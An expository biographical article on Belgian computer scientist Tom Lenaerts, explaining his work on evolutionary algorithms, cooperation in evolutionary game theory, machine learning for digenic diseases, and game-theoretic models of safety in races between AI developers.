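# Tom Lenaerts, from evolutionary computation to models of AI races

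## Training, posts and methods

Tom Lenaerts is a Belgian computer scientist and a full professor at the French-speaking Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB). He also holds a part-time post at the Dutch-speaking Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). Much of his research is about when self-interested individuals will cooperate, a question that also applies to competition between AI developers. A company that skips safety checks may reach the market first, but if every company skips them, all of them and the public may end up worse off. Game theorists call this kind of conflict between individual and group interests a social dilemma. Lenaerts had worked on evolution and cooperation for well over a decade by 2018, when he, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira and Francisco C. Santos began applying the mathematics of cooperation to AI developers and to the rules that might restrain them.

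### Career and institutional roles

Lenaerts received his doctorate from the VUB in 2003, according to a speaker's biography, VIB Conferences' *Tom Lenaerts*. He had worked there in Bernard Manderick's Adaptive Systems group. According to Lenaerts's personal web page, *Tom Lenaerts*, the group later became the Computational Modelling lab and then merged into the university's AI Lab. Luc Steels had founded the AI Lab in 1983, and according to VUB AI Lab (2023) it was the first on the European mainland. Ann Nowé, who leads it, has written papers with Lenaerts since 2001.

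Lenaerts then held postdoctoral posts at IRIDIA, the AI research institute in ULB's engineering faculty, and at the Switch lab of VIB, the Flemish institute for biotechnology. He gave a seminar at IRIDIA in January 2004. According to his ULB staff entry, *LENAERTS Tom*, he joined the university's Machine Learning Group in October 2008, four years after Gianluca Bontempi founded it. The two now head it together. The group applies machine learning to biology, among other fields, and Lenaerts's research on genetic disease is part of that work. He has been a professor at ULB since October 2018, according to the VUB's research portal. He is also an affiliated researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies how to build AI systems that serve human purposes.

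He helped found (IB)², the joint bioinformatics institute of the two Brussels universities, and directed it from 2017 to 2021. He was also a founder of FARI, their "AI for the common good" institute. Its researchers work with public bodies on uses of AI that serve residents, and it holds a regular conference in the city. He is now FARI's academic director. He dates the appointment to January 2025 on his personal page, but to 2024 in *Tom Lenaerts*, his Machine Learning Group profile.

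Sources also disagree about when Lenaerts left the board of BNVKI, the Benelux Association for Artificial Intelligence, which is the main body representing academic AI researchers in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. He joined the board in 2016, became vice-chair and ended as chair. His personal page gives 2021 as the end of his service, while FARI gives 2024. The later date looks more likely, because his VIB Conferences biography lists him as BNVKI chair at the same time as Belgian expert in the Global Partnership on AI, a position he held from 2022 to 2025. The partnership, an international body that advised governments on AI, has since become part of the OECD.

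In March 2019 he joined the board of AI4Belgium, a national coalition that promotes AI. He co-founded TRAIL, a network of laboratories for trustworthy AI in Wallonia with regional funding until 2027, and has been responsible for its work on interaction between people and AI since the end of 2024. He was general chair of the 2019 Benelux conferences on AI and machine learning, BNAIC and Benelearn, and of the fifth conference on Hybrid Human-Artificial Intelligence in 2026, all in Brussels.

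### Evolutionary computation and multilevel selection

Lenaerts began with evolutionary computation, which solves problems by varying a population of candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. In its best-known form, the genetic algorithm, the programmer decides how to represent candidates as strings of symbols, like genes along a chromosome, and how to score them. The program scores each string and selects parents, favoring those with high scores. It then combines pieces of two parents, changes a few symbols at random and repeats the process with the offspring.

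His early papers appear in the Machine Learning Group's *Journals and Conferences Publications*. In one of them, *Raising the dead* (2001), Jeroen Eggermont, Lenaerts and two colleagues gave evolutionary algorithms a memory of earlier cases. Eggermont and Lenaerts followed it in 2002 with a paper on problems that change while the algorithm runs, where an old solution may become useful again.

The larger theme of these years was evolutionary transitions, an idea from biology. In such a transition, simple units join into a more complex one that then lives and reproduces as a whole, as when single cells formed the first many-celled organisms. Lenaerts, Defaweux and colleagues (2001) presented a simple model of these transitions at the European Conference on Artificial Life. Anne Defaweux and Manderick, both at the VUB, co-wrote much of the work that followed. Units must cooperate before they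 can join, which raises the question of how cooperation survives when a unit could gain more by relying on its neighbours' cooperation without contributing.

Multilevel selection acts on individuals within groups and on the groups themselves. In *Analysis of Multilevel Replicator Dynamics for General Two-Strategy Social Dilemmas*, Cooney (2019) studies a version in which individuals compete on their own payoff and groups compete on their members' average payoff.

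A small calculation illustrates the two pressures. In one group of ten there are eight cooperators and two cheats, and in another there are two cooperators and eight cheats, so half of the twenty cooperate. Everyone benefits from having cooperators in the group, but cooperating leaves an individual with fewer offspring. In the first group each cooperator leaves 4 offspring and each cheat 5, while in the second each cooperator leaves 1 and each cheat 2. The share of cooperators therefore drops from 80 to 76 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. But the first group leaves 42 offspring and the second only 18, so 34 of the 60 offspring cooperate, and the share of cooperators in the whole population rises from 50 to 57 per cent. This gain will not last if the groups stay separate, because cheats keep spreading inside each one. For it to last, either the groups have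 to mix and re-form from time to time, or the successful ones have to replace the others.

Lenaerts gave a seminar at IRIDIA in 2004 titled *Analysis and Simulation of Intrademic Multilevel Selection*. "Intrademic" means that the groups form inside a single breeding population, or deme. He wanted to know under what conditions such a population settles into a given balance of types, and how the outcome differs from that of ordinary selection.

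He was also interested in the matter as an engineer, for two reasons. First, in some problems the traits that benefit a group correspond to better solutions. His example was Pareto-optimal solutions, in which no objective can improve without making another worse. An algorithm that rewards only individuals may lose such traits, just as cheats crowd out cooperators within a group. Second, he wanted to extend genetic algorithms to larger problems and more structured solutions, and evolutionary transitions suggested letting small units evolve first and combine later.

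Defaweux (2005) took up the question of scale a year later in an IRIDIA seminar, *Transition models as an incremental approach to problem solving*, proposing to build solutions piece by piece for problems whose parts depend on one another in ways not known beforehand. *The Evolutionary Transition Algorithm*, by Lenaerts, Defaweux and van Hemert, gives the fullest account of the resulting method. Its worked example is a puzzle with six variables, x1 to x6, each of which takes the value 1, 2 or 3. Nine constraints link pairs of variables: x1, x2 and x3 must all differ, as must x4, x5 and x6, while x1 must equal x4, x2 must equal x5, and x3 must equal x6.

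The algorithm starts from fragments that fix only a few variables. It pairs the fragments at random, pools each pair's values, picks one at random where two values conflict, and scores each fragment on the pooled result. Suppose one fragment sets x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, and its partner sets x3 = 3 and x6 = 3. Each alone would satisfy one of the nine constraints, but together they satisfy four, because the constraints also require x3 to differ from x1 and from x2.

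Each pair of fragments then gets two scores. The first is the share of all constraints that the pair satisfies, here 4/9. It determines which fragments reproduce, and so favours growth. The second counts only the constraints that the pair covers, here 4 satisfied out of 4, and determines whether the two should fuse. A selected fragment can copy itself, copy itself together with its partner, or, if the pair has completely solved its part of the puzzle, merge with its partner into a larger fragment. An older method, the messy genetic algorithm, also built large solutions from small ones, but it scored each fragment alone and ignored how well two worked together. Lenaerts and colleagues judged their algorithm promising for constraint puzzles but in need of much more study, so the hope about scale remains plausible but unproven.

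### Evolutionary game theory and the imitation rule

In the transition algorithm, a fragment's worth depends on its partner, and evolutionary game theory starts from the same dependence. It studies how strategies spread in a population when players more often copy those who earn more. Lenaerts came to it early, through programs that learn by trial and error alongside one another. In 2002 he wrote with Karl Tuyls, Katja Verbeeck, Manderick and others on the relation between learning agents and evolutionary dynamics. An article with Tuyls, Nowé and Manderick, listed in dblp's bibliography *Tom Lenaerts* as *An Evolutionary Game Theoretic Perspective on Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, followed in the philosophy journal *Synthese* in 2004. Equations that describe how a type spreads through a population can also describe how a learner shifts its weight from one action to another.

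Most of his later models of cooperation, and the models of AI developers that followed, use one method. It begins with a payoff matrix, a table of what each strategy earns in each pairing. In the stag hunt, for example, strategy A is to hunt stag, which takes two people, and strategy B is to hunt hare, which anyone can do alone.

| | Partner plays A | Partner plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **A (stag)** | 4 | 0 |
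| **B (hare)** | 3 | 2 |

The payoff π_AB is what an A player earns on meeting a B player, and the other pairs are written the same way. Here π_AA = 4, π_AB = 0, π_BA = 3 and π_BB = 2. Everyone does best if everyone hunts stag (A), but a stag hunter whose partner hunts hares (B) earns nothing.

Next comes the imitation rule. At each step the model picks one player at random, say an A player, and a second player for comparison, say a B player. The first switches to the second's strategy with probability

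1 / (1 + exp(−β(f_B − f_A)))

where f_A and f_B are the average payoffs of A players and B players in the population as it stands. The number β sets how strongly players respond to a difference in payoff. At β = 0 the probability is one half whatever the payoffs are. When β is large, players almost always copy a higher earner and almost never a lower one. In between, they sometimes copy somebody who is doing worse, and these errors matter, because without them a population could never leave a state in which any lone deviator loses.

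Suppose one of ten players hunts stag and the other nine hunt hares. The stag hunter earns 0. Each hare hunter meets the stag hunter once and the other hare hunters eight times, for an average of (3 + 8 × 2)/9, or about 2.11. With β = 0.1, the stag hunter switches to hares with probability 0.55 after comparing payoffs with a hare hunter, and a hare hunter switches to stag with probability 0.45 after comparing payoffs with the stag hunter. The odds are slightly against the stag hunter, but they improve as the number of stag hunters grows.

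Imitation cannot bring back a strategy that nobody plays, so the models add mutation, in which a player occasionally tries a strategy at random. The method assumes that mutation is so rare that each mutant strategy either dies out or takes over the whole population before the next mutation occurs. The population then spends nearly all its time in one of two states, all A or all B. The share of time it spends in each depends only on ρ_A, the chance that a single A player takes over a population of Bs, and ρ_B, the chance that a single B player takes over a population of As. The long-run share of time in the all-A state is ρ_A / (ρ_A + ρ_B).

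For the ten hunters with β = 0.1, the takeover chance is 5.6 per cent for stag hunting (ρ_A) and 11.3 per cent for hare hunting (ρ_B). If payoffs made no difference, both would be 10 per cent. The population therefore hunts stag about a third of the time and hares about two thirds, although the stag hunt feeds everybody better. With more than two strategies, the modeller calculates the takeover chance for every ordered pair of strategies and derives the long-run shares from these chances.

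There is a shortcut for judging which of two strategies will prevail. Under this imitation rule, the ratio ρ_A/ρ_B equals exp(βS), where S adds up the payoff gap f_A − f_B over every possible mix of the two strategies, from one A player to all but one. In a large population of N players, S is close to (N/2)(π_AA + π_AB − π_BA − π_BB). Its sign decides the matter, and so A beats B if

π_AA + π_AB > π_BA + π_BB.

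A strategy that passes this test is risk-dominant. It does better on average than its rival against an even mix of the two, and so tends to take over the population. In the stag hunt the sums are 4 + 0 = 4 for stag and 3 + 2 = 5 for hare, so hare is risk-dominant. Stag hunters earn more only when they make up over two thirds of a large population, and below that share imitation favours hare hunters. The test is most useful in games like this one, where each strategy is the best reply to itself. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma a defector earns more than a cooperator against either sort of partner, so defection always passes.

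The formula also shows how the method magnifies small differences. If the payoffs and β stay the same but the population size N rises from ten to a hundred, the time spent hunting stag falls from a third to about half of one per cent. A larger β has a similar effect. When a model of this kind puts a population in one state 99 per cent of the time, that figure depends as much on the choice of N and β as on the size of the payoff gap. It is therefore a safer guide to which state is favoured than to how strongly it is favoured.

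Two further assumptions are open to doubt. The first, that mutation is rare, suits games in which one strategy soon drives out the other. When each strategy does best against its rival, the two can coexist for a very long time, and a model in which the population jumps between states where everyone plays the same strategy fits less well. The second is that people learn by copying those who earn more, which they may not do. Lenaerts and Jelena Grujić examined this in an experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. The VUB portal lists the 2020 data under the question "Do people imitate when making decisions?"

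## Research on cooperation and on genetic disease

The stag-hunt calculation assumes that everyone meets everyone else. Real people deal with a limited number of others, and some have many more contacts than others do. Lenaerts studied this difference while at IRIDIA, with Francisco C. Santos, then a doctoral student there, and Jorge Pacheco, a physicist at the University of Lisbon. They published two papers on it in 2006. Google Scholar later named one of the papers a "classic" of game theory and decision science, according to Lenaerts's CV at the Université Libre de Bruxelles.

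### Cooperation on networks

In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts placed 10,000 simulated players on networks and had each play against all its neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The researchers varied T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1, which covered the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma (T above 1, S below 0) and the snowdrift game (T above 1, S between 0 and 1). The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck behind a bank of snow. Each would rather the other shovelled, but shovelling alone is better than staying stuck.

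They compared populations in which everyone plays everyone with networks in which players have four ties on average. In some of these networks, most players have a similar number of ties. In others, called scale-free, most players have very few ties and a few hubs have many.

In a prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.5 and S = −0.2, a cooperator with four neighbours, two of them defectors, earns 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, while a defector in the same position earns 2 × 1.5 = 3. With twenty neighbours, two of them defectors, the cooperator would earn 18 − 0.4 = 17.6 and the defector 18 × 1.5 = 27. A player's total payoff therefore depends on how many games it plays as well as on its strategy, but having more ties does not by itself favour cooperators.

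The two hubs fare differently once their neighbours imitate them. Neighbours copy a rich defector, and each one that does so stops adding to its income. Once eighteen of its twenty neighbours defect, the hub earns only 3. A cooperating hub gains from being copied, since every neighbour that starts to cooperate adds to its income. Under the paper's imitation rule, a player picks a neighbour at random, never copies a lower earner, and copies a higher earner with a probability that grows with the gap in earnings. If the two hubs are neighbours and the impoverished defector picks the cooperator, it has a 43 per cent chance of copying it. The former defector's small neighbours then tend to start cooperating too. Early on, while the defecting hub is still rich, the cooperating hub may copy it instead.

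Links between hubs matter a good deal for cooperation. Santos and his co-authors used a standard method for growing scale-free networks, in which newcomers prefer to attach to players who already have many ties. The oldest players become hubs and are connected to one another. On these networks defectors died out across the whole range of snowdrift games. When the researchers shuffled the ties but kept each player's number the same, cooperation fell, though it stayed much higher than in a population without structure. In their 2007 review of this research, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, Szabó and Fáth reported that cutting the ties between hubs makes cooperation collapse.

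Even on scale-free networks, cooperators did not win every prisoner's dilemma. A heavy loss from being exploited (a very negative S) hurt them more than a high temptation to defect. Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012), in *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, later described how an uneven network makes the whole population behave as if it faced a coordination problem, even though each pair still plays a prisoner's dilemma. As in the stag hunt, cooperation then spreads once enough players have adopted it.

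The result also depends on the assumption that players collect income from all their ties at no cost. Naoki Masuda showed in 2007 that even a modest cost of taking part in each game can remove the advantage of uneven networks, because hubs have the highest total costs. *Spatial clustering and heterogeneity in evolutionary games on structured populations* (2017) describes a model in which such networks sometimes hinder cooperation.

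### Dropping a defector

The second 2006 paper aimed to address another weakness of fixed networks. Suppose a cooperator pays a cost c to give a neighbour a benefit b. Hisashi Ohtsuki and colleagues had found that, when payoffs influence imitation only weakly, a lone cooperator has a chance on a fixed network only if b/c exceeds the average number of ties. Film actors, linked by the films they have shared, average about 30 ties, so cooperation among them would need a benefit more than about 30 times its cost.

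In *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts let players change partners. Everyone wants to keep cooperating neighbours and leave defecting ones, so ties between two cooperators last, while all others can be broken. When a cooperator wants to leave a defector who wants to stay, the outcome is random, with odds that favour the higher earner. If the cooperator wins, it moves the tie to a random neighbour of the defector, which is a reasonable choice because the defector has also been seeking out cooperators.

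With b = 2 and c = 1, a cooperator with thirty ties, half of them to cooperators, earns 0, and a defector in the same position earns 30. At the selection strength used in the paper, β = 0.005, the cooperator still wins the dispute 46 per cent of the time. If the two compared earnings, the cooperator would copy the defector 54 per cent of the time. The ratio W, which measures how often players change partners relative to how often they change strategy, determines the outcome.

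The simulations began with 1,000 players, half of them cooperators, all with the same number of ties. At W = 0 nobody changes partners and defectors win. With thirty ties each and b/c = 2, cooperators took over once W passed about 4, or four attempts to adjust a tie for every comparison of strategies. The threshold rises with the number of ties, because players have more bad ties to replace. Near the threshold, the few surviving cooperators attract so many ties that they become hubs, and the network on its own comes to resemble the uneven networks of the first paper.

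This model assumes that players recognise defectors without error, that changing partners carries no penalty, that new partners never refuse, and that everyone reacts equally fast. In *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (2008), Sven Van Segbroeck, Santos, Nowé, Pacheco and Lenaerts dropped the last assumption and let reaction speed evolve. Defectors came to react faster than cooperators, because nobody wants to stay with them and they must keep looking for new victims. Their frequent changes of partner made the network more uneven, which helped cooperators survive but also kept them from eliminating defectors.

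### Tests with people

The main objection to the work on fixed networks comes from experiments. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a prisoner's dilemma* (2012), Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had more than 1,200 people play on either a regular grid or an uneven network. Cooperation was about equally low on both. Participants paid little attention to what their neighbours earned. They were more likely to cooperate if many neighbours had just done so, especially if they had cooperated themselves. This challenges the proposed mechanism, because a hub's high income can spread cooperation only if people copy high earners.

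Later experiments have answered part of the objection. David Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, found that people on fixed networks kept cooperating when b/c exceeded the number of neighbours, as Ohtsuki's rule predicts. This supports the idea that network structure can help, but not that hubs play a special role. The evidence from human subjects is stronger for changing partners, the subject of the less famous of the two 2006 papers. In an experiment by Rand, Samuel Arbesman and Nicholas Christakis (2011), cooperation decayed when ties were fixed or changed only rarely, and held up when participants could revise them often. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review from 2021, also concludes that choosing one's partners can sustain cooperation in small and large populations.

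### How the collaboration began

Santos connected Brussels with Lisbon. He was a doctoral fellow at IRIDIA from 2005 to 2007, with European Marie Curie funding, and then a postdoctoral researcher in ULB's Machine Learning Group until 2010, according to his CV at the Instituto Superior Técnico. He spent 2010–11 at the Universidade Nova de Lisboa, where The Anh Han was writing a doctorate under Professor Luís Moniz Pereira. Contact may go back further, because *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* (Pacheco, Pinheiro and Santos, 2009) lists both ULB and CENTRIA, Pereira's research centre, among its affiliations.

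Han's thesis concerned how agents can work out what others intend and what they can do when they cannot, such as asking the other party to commit. In the acknowledgements of *Intention Recognition, Commitment and Their Roles in the Evolution of Cooperation*, Han (2012) thanks Santos for guidance on the evolutionary part and for helping to make scientific connections. Lenaerts was one of the examiners in May 2012, and Santos sat on the jury. According to his CV, Han came to Brussels that October for two years as a postdoctoral fellow at the VUB's AI Lab and a visitor in Lenaerts's group at ULB. The Flemish research foundation FWO paid for the fellowship. He then moved to Teesside University in England, but the four went on publishing together.

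### Commitments before the game

The thesis already contained a simple model of commitment, which Han had published with Pereira and Santos. Once he was in Brussels, the three developed it with Lenaerts. In *Good Agreements Make Good Friends*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2013) studied a prisoner's dilemma that two players play only once, without reputations or a network to support cooperation. Before the game, a player may propose that both cooperate. Arranging the agreement costs the proposer ε. A partner who accepts and then defects must pay the proposer compensation δ. If the partner refuses, the two do not play, and both get nothing.

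Besides proposers, the population contains four types. Plain cooperators accept every agreement and always cooperate. Plain defectors refuse every agreement. Fake committers accept and then defect. Free-riders never arrange an agreement, but cooperate if somebody else does and defect otherwise. The table shows what happens when each type meets a proposer, using the paper's example values of b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.25 and δ = 4.

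| Partner | Proposer earns | Partner earns |
|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Plain cooperator | 0.75 | 1 |
| Plain defector | 0 | 0 |
| Fake committer | 2.75 | −2 |
| Free-rider | 0.75 | 1 |

Two proposers share the cost on average, since either may be the one who arranges the agreement. The test of risk dominance then gives the conditions under which proposers win. Against free-riders, a proposer earns (b − c − ε/2) from its own kind and (b − c − ε) from a free-rider. A free-rider earns b − c from a proposer and nothing from another free-rider, because neither of them proposes and both defect. The proposer's sum is larger when

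ε < 2(b − c)/3.

The same comparison with fake committers gives

δ > c + 3ε/4.

Plain defectors are easier to beat, so these two conditions are enough. In the example, arranging an agreement must cost less than 0.67 and the compensation, δ, must exceed 1.19. Once δ is well above its threshold, raising it further changes little, because no amount of compensation deters free-riders, who never break an agreement. The cost of arranging agreements therefore matters more than the compensation.

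Cooperation does not become permanent even when both conditions hold. Plain cooperators can replace proposers because they do slightly better, benefiting from agreements without arranging any. Defectors then exploit the plain cooperators, and proposers displace the defectors. The population repeats this cycle but spends most of its time in the state where everyone proposes.

A proposer can also refuse to play unless the partner pays half the cost, so free-riders must either pay their share or forgo the game. The limit on ε then triples to 2(b − c), and the compensation need only exceed c + ε/4.

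Han and his co-authors compared agreements with punishment after the fact, in which a player pays to impose a loss on a defector. Punishers who paid about 0.05 had to impose a loss of about 14 to produce as much cooperation as cheap agreements did. When agreements were expensive and proposers bore the whole cost, punishment worked better because it also affected the free-riders. Another advantage of agreements is that they bind only those who accept them, whereas people can also punish cooperators.

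All this assumes that someone can force a cheat to pay compensation. If compensation arrives only with probability p, then p × δ has to pass the test. In the example, a penalty of 4 collected one time in four is worth 1, which is below the required 1.19, so fake committers have the advantage. The model also lets the proposer walk away from a defector without loss.

Walking away is harder when a group is creating something that everyone will use. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts studied this case in *Avoiding or Restricting Defectors in Public Goods Games?* (2014), which was published in a journal in 2015. In a public goods game, members of a group may pay into a pot, which grows and is then divided equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Suppose there are five members, a contribution is 1 and the pot triples. If all five pay in, each gains 2. If one holds back, the other four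 gain 1.4 each and the free-rider gains 2.4, so a member can gain more by refusing to commit.

The committed members can respond in two ways. They can cancel the project unless everybody commits, in which case the free-rider gets nothing, but each of them loses the 1.4. Or they can go ahead and pay to restrict what the free-rider receives, such as by fencing off a resource. In the example, halving the free-rider's share would leave it with 1.2, less than the 2 it would gain by joining, before the cost of arranging the agreement. The committed members would still do better than by cancelling if the restriction cost each of them less than 1.4. Han and his co-authors found that both responses can support cooperation, but that restriction becomes the better one as its cost falls.

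In *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015) modelled longer agreements, in which partners play repeatedly and sometimes defect by accident. Without any means of repair, the injured party does best to take revenge by defecting for the rest of the agreement. An apology can save the relationship, but it has to cost enough to be sincere, because otherwise players can defect on purpose and apologise each time. In *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* (2017), the same group returned to players who accept agreements without ever paying to propose them, and argued that cooperation may sometimes depend on their presence.

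### Diseases that involve more than one gene

Lenaerts has also done separate research in medical genetics. Geneticists searching for the cause of a rare disease usually look for a single faulty gene, but in some patients no single variant, or change in the DNA, explains the illness. A disease is called digenic if it involves variants in two genes and oligogenic if it involves variants in a few. In a digenic disease, a parent who carries one of the variants may be healthy, while a child who inherits both falls ill.

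Researchers needed examples of such cases to study them with machine learning, so the Brussels group collected them from the medical literature in DIDA, a database of digenic diseases. According to Lenaerts's CV, *Nucleic Acids Research* nominated the 2016 article about the database as a breakthrough. In *Understanding mutational effects in digenic diseases*, Andrea Gazzo and colleagues (2017) used DIDA to separate two kinds of case. In one, the disease appears only if both genes carry a variant. In the other, a variant in one gene is enough to cause the disease, and a variant in the second changes its severity or the age at which it begins. Their program learned to distinguish the two kinds using properties of the variants, the genes and the relation between the genes.

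In *Predicting disease-causing variant combinations*, Sofia Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) presented VarCoPP, a classifier that predicts whether a pair of variants is harmful. They trained it on about 200 harmful pairs from DIDA and on pairs found in participants in the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. Its inputs include how much each variant is likely to disturb its protein, how well the body tolerates the loss of one copy of each gene, and how closely the two genes are related biologically. Because neutral pairs vastly outnumber known harmful ones, the team trained 500 models, each on the harmful pairs and a different sample of neutral ones, and combined their votes. Each model is built from decision trees, so a geneticist can also see which properties led to a prediction.

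VarCoPP attaches confidence labels to its highest scores. About 5 per cent of neutral pairs reach the 95 per cent label, and about 1 per cent reach the 99 per cent label. Even these low error rates can produce many false positives for one patient. One hundred candidate variants in different genes make 4,950 pairs, and about 50 of those would reach the 99 per cent label even if all were neutral. The classifier can therefore shorten the list that a geneticist has to examine, but it cannot make a diagnosis by itself. It is also limited by the small number of known harmful pairs, which come from the diseases and genes that researchers have studied most.

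In his Machine Learning Group profile, Lenaerts lists the analysis of oligogenic diseases using machine learning and other AI techniques as the first of his current projects, before those on social dilemmas and on trust between people and AI.

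## The model of an AI race

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, awarded Han $224,747 to study how to keep rival AI developers to a safety agreement. Elon Musk paid for this grant and nine others, which totalled about $2 million, as Conn (2018) reported in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Han was the principal investigator, with Pereira in Lisbon and Lenaerts in Brussels as partners. The project ran from November 2018 to July 2021, according to Teesside University.

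Han told the institute that the grant was a chance to check whether the group's earlier results on commitments held for AI development, and to advise policy makers on when to regulate. In a gloomier announcement, the Vrije Universiteit Brussel described an "AI excellence war" between countries and companies, and warned that unforeseen consequences usually have the strongest impact.

In 2019, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* to build a basic model of the race and then add rewards and punishments, at first between developers and later from an institution. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, the first team to build a very powerful AI gains so much that every team has a reason to skimp on safety. The model left out how teams change their behaviour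 as they see others succeed and how incentives could influence them, and Han, Pereira and Lenaerts wanted to add both.

They also argued that the risk in an AI race falls more on the individual developer who takes it, whereas in models of climate change everyone suffers if the group fails. This modelling choice shaped the work that followed.

### How the race works

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes two developers who each need W steps to reach a dominant position in some field of AI. A safe developer completes one step per round and pays a cost c each time. An unsafe one pays nothing and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a prize B, and developers who finish together split it. Santos joined the team for the full model, which was published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2020 and is known as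 DSAIR in later papers.

Meanwhile, the two developers share a market worth b per round in proportion to their speeds. In each round, an unsafe developer is found out with probability p_fo and then earns nothing from the market that round. An unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster that destroys all its gains. The probability of disaster is p_r for a developer that is never safe, and proportionally lower for one that is safe part of the time.

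Developers follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or conditional. Conditional developers start safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. The average payoffs per round for the two unconditional strategies are as follows.

| Developer | Rival | Developer's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c |
| Safe | Unsafe | (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
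| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/W + (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1)] |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p_r) × [sB/(2W) + (1 − p_fo²) × b/2] |

A safe developer never wins the prize against an unsafe one, but it gets the whole market in any round when the rival's unsafe conduct is discovered. Strategies then spread by the imitation rule used in the earlier work on cooperation.

### Short races

In a short race the prize per round, B/W, is far larger than the market income b, so the terms in b and c hardly matter. Two safe developers then earn B/(2W) each, and two unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Safe work is better for both if

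p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Whether safe work also spreads depends on risk dominance, which compares what the two strategies earn in total against one rival of each kind. A safe developer gets B/(2W) against a safe rival and next to nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets (1 − p_r) × sB/W and (1 − p_r) × sB/(2W). Safe work therefore prevails only if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

In the compliance zone, above the higher boundary, safe work is best and prevails. In the innovation zone, below the lower boundary, the risk is small enough that unsafe work is best and prevails. In the dilemma zone between them, developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but imitation leads them to work unsafely. Han and colleagues argue that regulation is needed only in the dilemma zone. In the innovation zone, forcing developers to work safely would lower their payoffs.

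Suppose unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work (s = 1.5), with c = 1, b = 4, W = 100, B = 10,000 and p_fo = 0.5. The boundaries are then at risks of 0.33 and 0.78. The table shows the payoffs for one risk level in each zone.

| Disaster risk p_r | Safe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Unsafe against unsafe | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 51 | 1.8 | 121 | 61.2 | Innovation |
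| 0.6 | 51 | 1.8 | 60.5 | 30.6 | Dilemma |
| 0.9 | 51 | 1.8 | 15.1 | 7.7 | Compliance |

At a risk of 0.6, two safe developers earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 30.6 each. But a developer that turns unsafe while its rival stays safe earns 60.5 and leaves the rival with 1.8. Unsafe work earns more whatever the rival does, like defection in a prisoner's dilemma, so it spreads. It also spreads at a risk of 0.2, but there two unsafe developers earn 61.2 each, more than the 51 they would earn if both were safe.

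At 0.9 the game resembles the stag hunt. A developer does best to work safely if its rival does, but against an unsafe rival it earns 7.7 by being unsafe and 1.8 by being safe. An industry that starts out unsafe could therefore remain so for some time, even in the compliance zone.

Conditional developers, which start safe and then copy their rival, do not change the boundaries for short races. Copying one's partner is a good defence against exploitation in ordinary repeated games, but in a short race one safe round at the start is enough to lose. In the example, a conditional developer earns about 1.5 against an unsafe rival, slightly less than a developer that stays safe throughout.

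The innovation zone depends on counting payoffs per round. Two unsafe developers win the same prize as two safe ones, but after 67 rounds instead of 100. In the example, each safe developer earns 5,100 over the whole race, as would each unsafe one if there were no disaster. If only the total mattered, any risk of disaster would make safe work better, and there would be no innovation zone. The zone makes sense if finishing early has value of its own, for instance because developers can start the next project sooner.

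Detection has almost no effect in a short race, because a developer caught acting unsafely loses some market income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the developer loses that income for many rounds after being caught, and the short-race boundaries did not change. Their advice to focus on the speed of development in short races follows partly from the assumption that a developer who is caught can still win the prize, and a regulator able to withhold it would have much more influence.

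### Long races

If the race takes a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and market income decides the outcome. Speed then no longer affects whether safe or unsafe work is better for the developers as a group. Safe work is better if

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²)).

With b = 4, c = 1 and p_fo = 0.5, this boundary is again 0.33. At a risk of 0.2, two safe developers earn about 1 each per round, and two unsafe developers earn about 1.2 each. Safe development still prevails because a safe developer facing an unsafe rival earns 1.8, much of it from rounds in which the rival loses its customers. The dilemma is now reversed, since developers choose safety even though they would earn more if both were unsafe.

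Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should encourage risk-taking in such cases, for instance by monitoring less. With no monitoring, unsafe work would prevail in this example and each developer would earn about 1.6. They also found that an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest payoffs when the risk of disaster is high.

Part of this result depends on a questionable entry in the payoff table. Against an unsafe rival, a conditional developer is unsafe in every round but the first, yet the table assigns it no disaster risk of its own. If it faced the same risk as its rival, conditional developers would prevail only where safe work is also best for the group, and would no longer be too cautious. This changes the result in cases with little monitoring and moderate risk. It does not affect the example above, where developers who are always safe prevail on their own.

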